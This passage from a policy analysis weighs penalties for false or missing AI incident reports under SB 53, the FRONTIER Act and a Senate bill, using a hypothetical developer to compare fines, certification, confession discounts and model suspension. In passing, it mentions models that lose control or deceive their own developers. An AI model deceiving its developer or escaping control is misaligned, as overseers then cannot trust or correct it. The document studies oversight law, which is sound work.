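Federal agencies can also bar a dishonest company from new contracts, usually for up to three years, without waiting for a conviction. They could treat a deliberately false or missing notification as evidence of dishonesty, whether or not it was public. The threat is weaker for the largest developers, because agencies hesitate to bar a supplier they depend on and the contracts can be small relative to the company's revenue. The Pentagon's 2025 contracts with four AI companies were worth up to $200 million each, about a day's revenue for Tarn.

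| Existing sanction | False public statement | False confidential notification | Missing notification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud | Yes, if it misled investors | Not normally | Only if the silence made another statement misleading |
| False Claims Act | Yes, if it helped the company get federal money | Yes, on the same condition | Only if reporting was a condition of payment |
| Ban on federal contracts | Possible | Possible | Possible, if deliberate |
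| Claims by private customers | Yes, if they relied on it or their contract repeated it | Rarely | Rarely |

### The proposals in December 2026

OpenAI published its request to strengthen SB 53 on August 21. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, describes it as the first such call from a major AI lab. OpenAI wants the law to cover models during training and testing, make developers monitor them for serious incidents, and require better cybersecurity. Constantin does not list a higher penalty among the requested changes.

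No bill to amend SB 53 is pending. California's unfinished bills lapsed on November 30, when the legislative session ended, and the new Legislature first meets on December 7.

U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the Great American AI Act (GAAIA) as a discussion draft in June, according to the Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026). Industry, civil society and labor groups opposed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). In July the sponsors introduced a separate bill on frontier models, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which they had developed as part of the same framework.

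The older U.S. Senate bill, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, would make developers take part in a federal testing program and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. It sets a fine of "not less than" $1 million a day, with no maximum, though news reports often describe the penalty as $1 million a day.

| Bill | Penalty | Status |
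|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Up to $1 million per violation, with each day a separate violation; $10,000 a day for a missing or false registration | Introduced July 23, 2026; pending in House committee in September |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | At least $1 million a day | Introduced September 29, 2025; still in Senate committee in June 2026 |

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) gives the status of the House bill, and Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) gives that of the Senate bill. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that 11 AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The House and Senate bills will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends in early January. Their sponsors could reintroduce them, but *The New Congress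 Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) notes that any new law would have to survive a veto from a president who favors light regulation.

### Higher caps and fines based on sales

Raising the state caps would increase the penalty without changing the gain from lying or the chance of detection. To deter Tarn from a lie that gains it $65 million, with a 20% chance of having to pay the penalty, the cap would have to be about $324 million. That is 65% of a year's revenue for the smallest company that California counts as large. A judge could impose less on a small company, but its investors and insurers would have to plan for the maximum.

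A fine based on revenue avoids this problem. US federal sentencing guidelines already do something similar for price-fixing, where a company's fine starts at 20% of its sales in the affected market. The equivalent for AI would be a share of sales from the model the false report was about. Tarn expects its new model to add 5% to its revenue, or about $3.4 billion a year, and 20% of that is about $675 million. A fine of that size would deter the lie if Tarn's chance of paying it exceeded 10%. Counting only the model's sales would also avoid basing SpaceX's fine for a false report about Grok on its sales of satellite internet.

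Neither federal bill bases the penalty on revenue, and recent history suggests that a revenue-based penalty would be hard to pass. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules on frontier AI by the think tank CSIS, found that the heaviest state proposals had failed, while those close to existing industry practice had become law. Lawmakers seem more willing to set a penalty of up to $1 million per day.

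### Penalties that grow daily

In the earlier example, Tarn discovered the deleted log entries on March 2 and reported them on April 16. The FRONTIER Act would require a report within 72 hours, so Tarn would be 42 days late and could owe $42 million, compared with probably $1 million in California.

Daily penalties are less certain to apply to false statements. Tarn could argue that it made its false statement once, on the day it published the report. The government would reply that the violation continues until Tarn corrects the statement. If the government won, Tarn's lie about its model's hacking ability would become unprofitable after about 324 days, again assuming a 20% chance of paying the maximum.

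However, a daily penalty can discourage a company that is already hiding an incident from confessing. At the maximum rate, Tarn would face a $100 million penalty if it confessed after 100 days of silence. If it stayed silent, its expected penalty would be $20 million, plus $200,000 for each further day, so confessing would be cheaper only if Tarn expected to hide the incident for at least another 400 days. A daily penalty therefore needs a discount for late confessions, but the FRONTIER Act doesn't include one.

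The Senate bill's minimum fine would take a much larger share of revenue from smaller companies. One million dollars is about 0.5% of Tarn's daily revenue, but 73% of the daily revenue of a company that earns $500 million a year. The bill has no revenue threshold, and it covers anyone who "substantially modifies" a model above the compute threshold. A fine with a minimum and no maximum would invite a challenge under the constitutional ban on excessive fines, although the Supreme Court has never decided whether that ban protects companies.

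The FRONTIER Act also has no revenue threshold for its basic reporting duties, and its daily penalty applies to every frontier developer. The LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace* welcomes this, because the June draft would have let a well-funded laboratory with no revenue train frontier models without having to file any reports. The usual objection, that such penalties keep small companies out of the market, is weak for training itself, since a run above the compute threshold costs around $140 million in rented computing. The objection is stronger for audits and monitoring, but the bill requires audits only of developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years.

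### More incidents to report

A wider definition of a reportable incident could deter misreporting more than a higher penalty would. The FRONTIER Act would make developers report any loss of control of a frontier model, and any theft of its weights, even if nobody was hurt. The July attack on Hugging Face would have been reportable. Victims, employees and auditors could then expose a developer's failure to file such a report, which California doesn't currently require.

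OpenAI's request would make developers monitor models in training, so it would penalize a company that avoided discovering incidents by not looking. OpenAI defines the incidents narrowly, as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise confidential information. The word "could" would cover some near misses, but a model that only deceived its own developer would fall outside the definition.

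Monitoring costs money. OpenAI wrote that its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported, and one executive told Fortune that competitors might be less able to absorb such costs. OpenAI may therefore gain from the rule it is asking for, which is a good reason to check the details but not to reject the idea.

Companies may also report too much. The FRONTIER Act doesn't define "loss of control", and OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 such events in testing. Under a penalty of $1 million a day, a careful lawyer would report every strange result. Banks already do this because they face heavy penalties for failing to report suspicious payments and almost none for reporting harmless ones. US financial institutions filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in 2023.

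AI regulators would have far fewer reports to read. If a dozen developers each filed 100 a year, officials would receive about 23 a week. A competent team could sort those, especially if developers could list minor events in their quarterly summaries, but it would need funding. The June draft would have authorized $100 million a year for the federal center in charge of AI reporting and audits, according to a commentary by the Institute for Law & AI. The FRONTIER Act has no comparable budget, although it would let state attorneys general receive reports and sue over violations.

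### A signature from a named officer

A fine on the company may not worry the manager who decides what goes into the report. Since 2002 the Sarbanes-Oxley Act has required the chief executive and chief financial officer of every listed US company to certify its financial reports. An officer who knowingly certifies a false report faces up to ten years in prison and a $1 million fine, or up to 20 years and $5 million if the crime was willful.

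The FRONTIER Act would require outside assessors to sign their reports, but would not require a developer's officers to certify the developer's own reports. The developer would only have to name contacts for official inquiries. For the largest developers, the lead assessor would have to certify that an assessment is accurate and omits nothing material. An assessor that knew of a misstatement could lose its license, though the bill sets no fine for this.

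Certification could easily fail if officers signed without asking questions. Richard Scrushy of the hospital company HealthSouth was the first chief executive tried for false certification. His lawyers argued that subordinates had deceived him, and the jury acquitted him in 2005, although five of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to their part in the fraud.

An AI law could likewise require signatures from the chief executive and the head of safety testing. Sarbanes-Oxley also makes officers certify that they have set up procedures to bring important facts to their attention. At Tarn, a similar rule would give the executive who signs a personal reason to ask the engineers about the logs.

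The likely side effect is defensive drafting. Lawyers for an officer worried about penalties might replace "the model can find serious software flaws" with pages of qualifications. Standard questions with definite answers, such as whether a model passed a named test and on what date, would limit this. The FRONTIER Act takes a small step in that direction by requiring machine-readable summaries, which are meant to make developers' claims easier to verify.

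### Discounts for prompt confession

The Environmental Protection Agency reduces fines for companies that report their own violations, and a similar policy would suit AI. A company that finds a violation through its own audits, discloses it within 21 days and corrects it promptly can avoid all of the punitive part of the fine. The agency may still recover whatever the company saved by breaking the rule. Under such a policy, Tarn would give up the profit from an early launch but pay no further penalty. Repeat offenders would not qualify.

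Neither federal bill offers such a discount. In *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, Dunne (2026) sees the GAAIA draft as product-safety legislation. US product-safety law does reward speed, since a company that reports a dangerous product and recalls it within 20 working days can avoid an official finding that the product was hazardous.

The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* calls for stronger incentives to report voluntarily. It notes that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a library of software packages, and has not said whether it told the AI Office about the June breach of an Australian government health portal.

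Discounts would also make companies less afraid to investigate themselves. Many now route investigations through lawyers to keep the findings privileged. Congress addressed a similar fear in its 2022 law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, which bars anyone from using a company's incident report as evidence against it in court. The law does not extend that protection to the company's ordinary records.

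The FRONTIER Act requires officials to restrict access to incident reports but doesn't bar their use in court. It expressly exempts the assessors' reports from federal freedom-of-information requests, but not incident reports. A company might still keep an incident report secret under the general exemption for confidential business information, but it could not be sure of that when it filed.

### Suspending the model

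Suspending a model takes away the sales that its developer lied to protect. If officials made Tarn withdraw its new model, the company would lose about $9 million a day, nine times the maximum daily penalty for one violation under the FRONTIER Act. If Tarn had a 20% chance of being caught, a five-week suspension would cancel its expected gain from launching a week early. The Senate bill comes closest to this, because it would ban a developer from deploying a model until the developer had provided what officials requested.

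Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use, but only because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A false report alone would not justify a suspension. The first order would last at most 45 days, and defying it could cost a company $10 million a day. The bill would also ban large developers from developing or operating a frontier model without a current registration, and a court could enforce that ban. So in theory a company could keep training a model after lying about an incident, but have to stop if it lacked a current registration.

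Suspension also hurts customers who did nothing wrong, and officials might never be willing to use it against a model that hospitals or banks depended on. A pause on new releases would be a more credible threat, because existing services would keep running while the developer filed a corrected report and someone checked it.

### Forced speech and the federal trade-off

As with SB 53, companies could challenge any of these reforms as compelled speech. Courts usually let governments require factual, uncontroversial disclosures from businesses, but in 2015 a federal appeals court in Washington struck down part of a rule that made companies publicly describe some products as not "conflict free" if they might contain minerals that had funded war in central Africa. A developer could make a similar argument against having to publish an official judgment that its model is dangerous.

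Confidential incident reports are easier to defend, and a ban on knowing lies to the government is safer still. The FRONTIER Act's wording is riskier because it would also ban a developer from knowingly conveying "a false impression" in its transparency report, even with literally true statements.

That ban is also narrower than California's. It covers only the public transparency report, so it would not apply to a false incident report or a misleading interview. The bill would stop states from enforcing their own rules on frontier AI transparency, audits and incident reports. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the bill's targets. General consumer laws, like the one California is using against OpenAI, would still apply.

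A developer that lied in a confidential incident report could still face criminal prosecution, but a conviction is much harder to win than the civil penalty California can seek now. Adding incident reports and risk summaries to the bill's false-statement ban would fix this by extending the daily penalty to those documents, which investors and customers never see.
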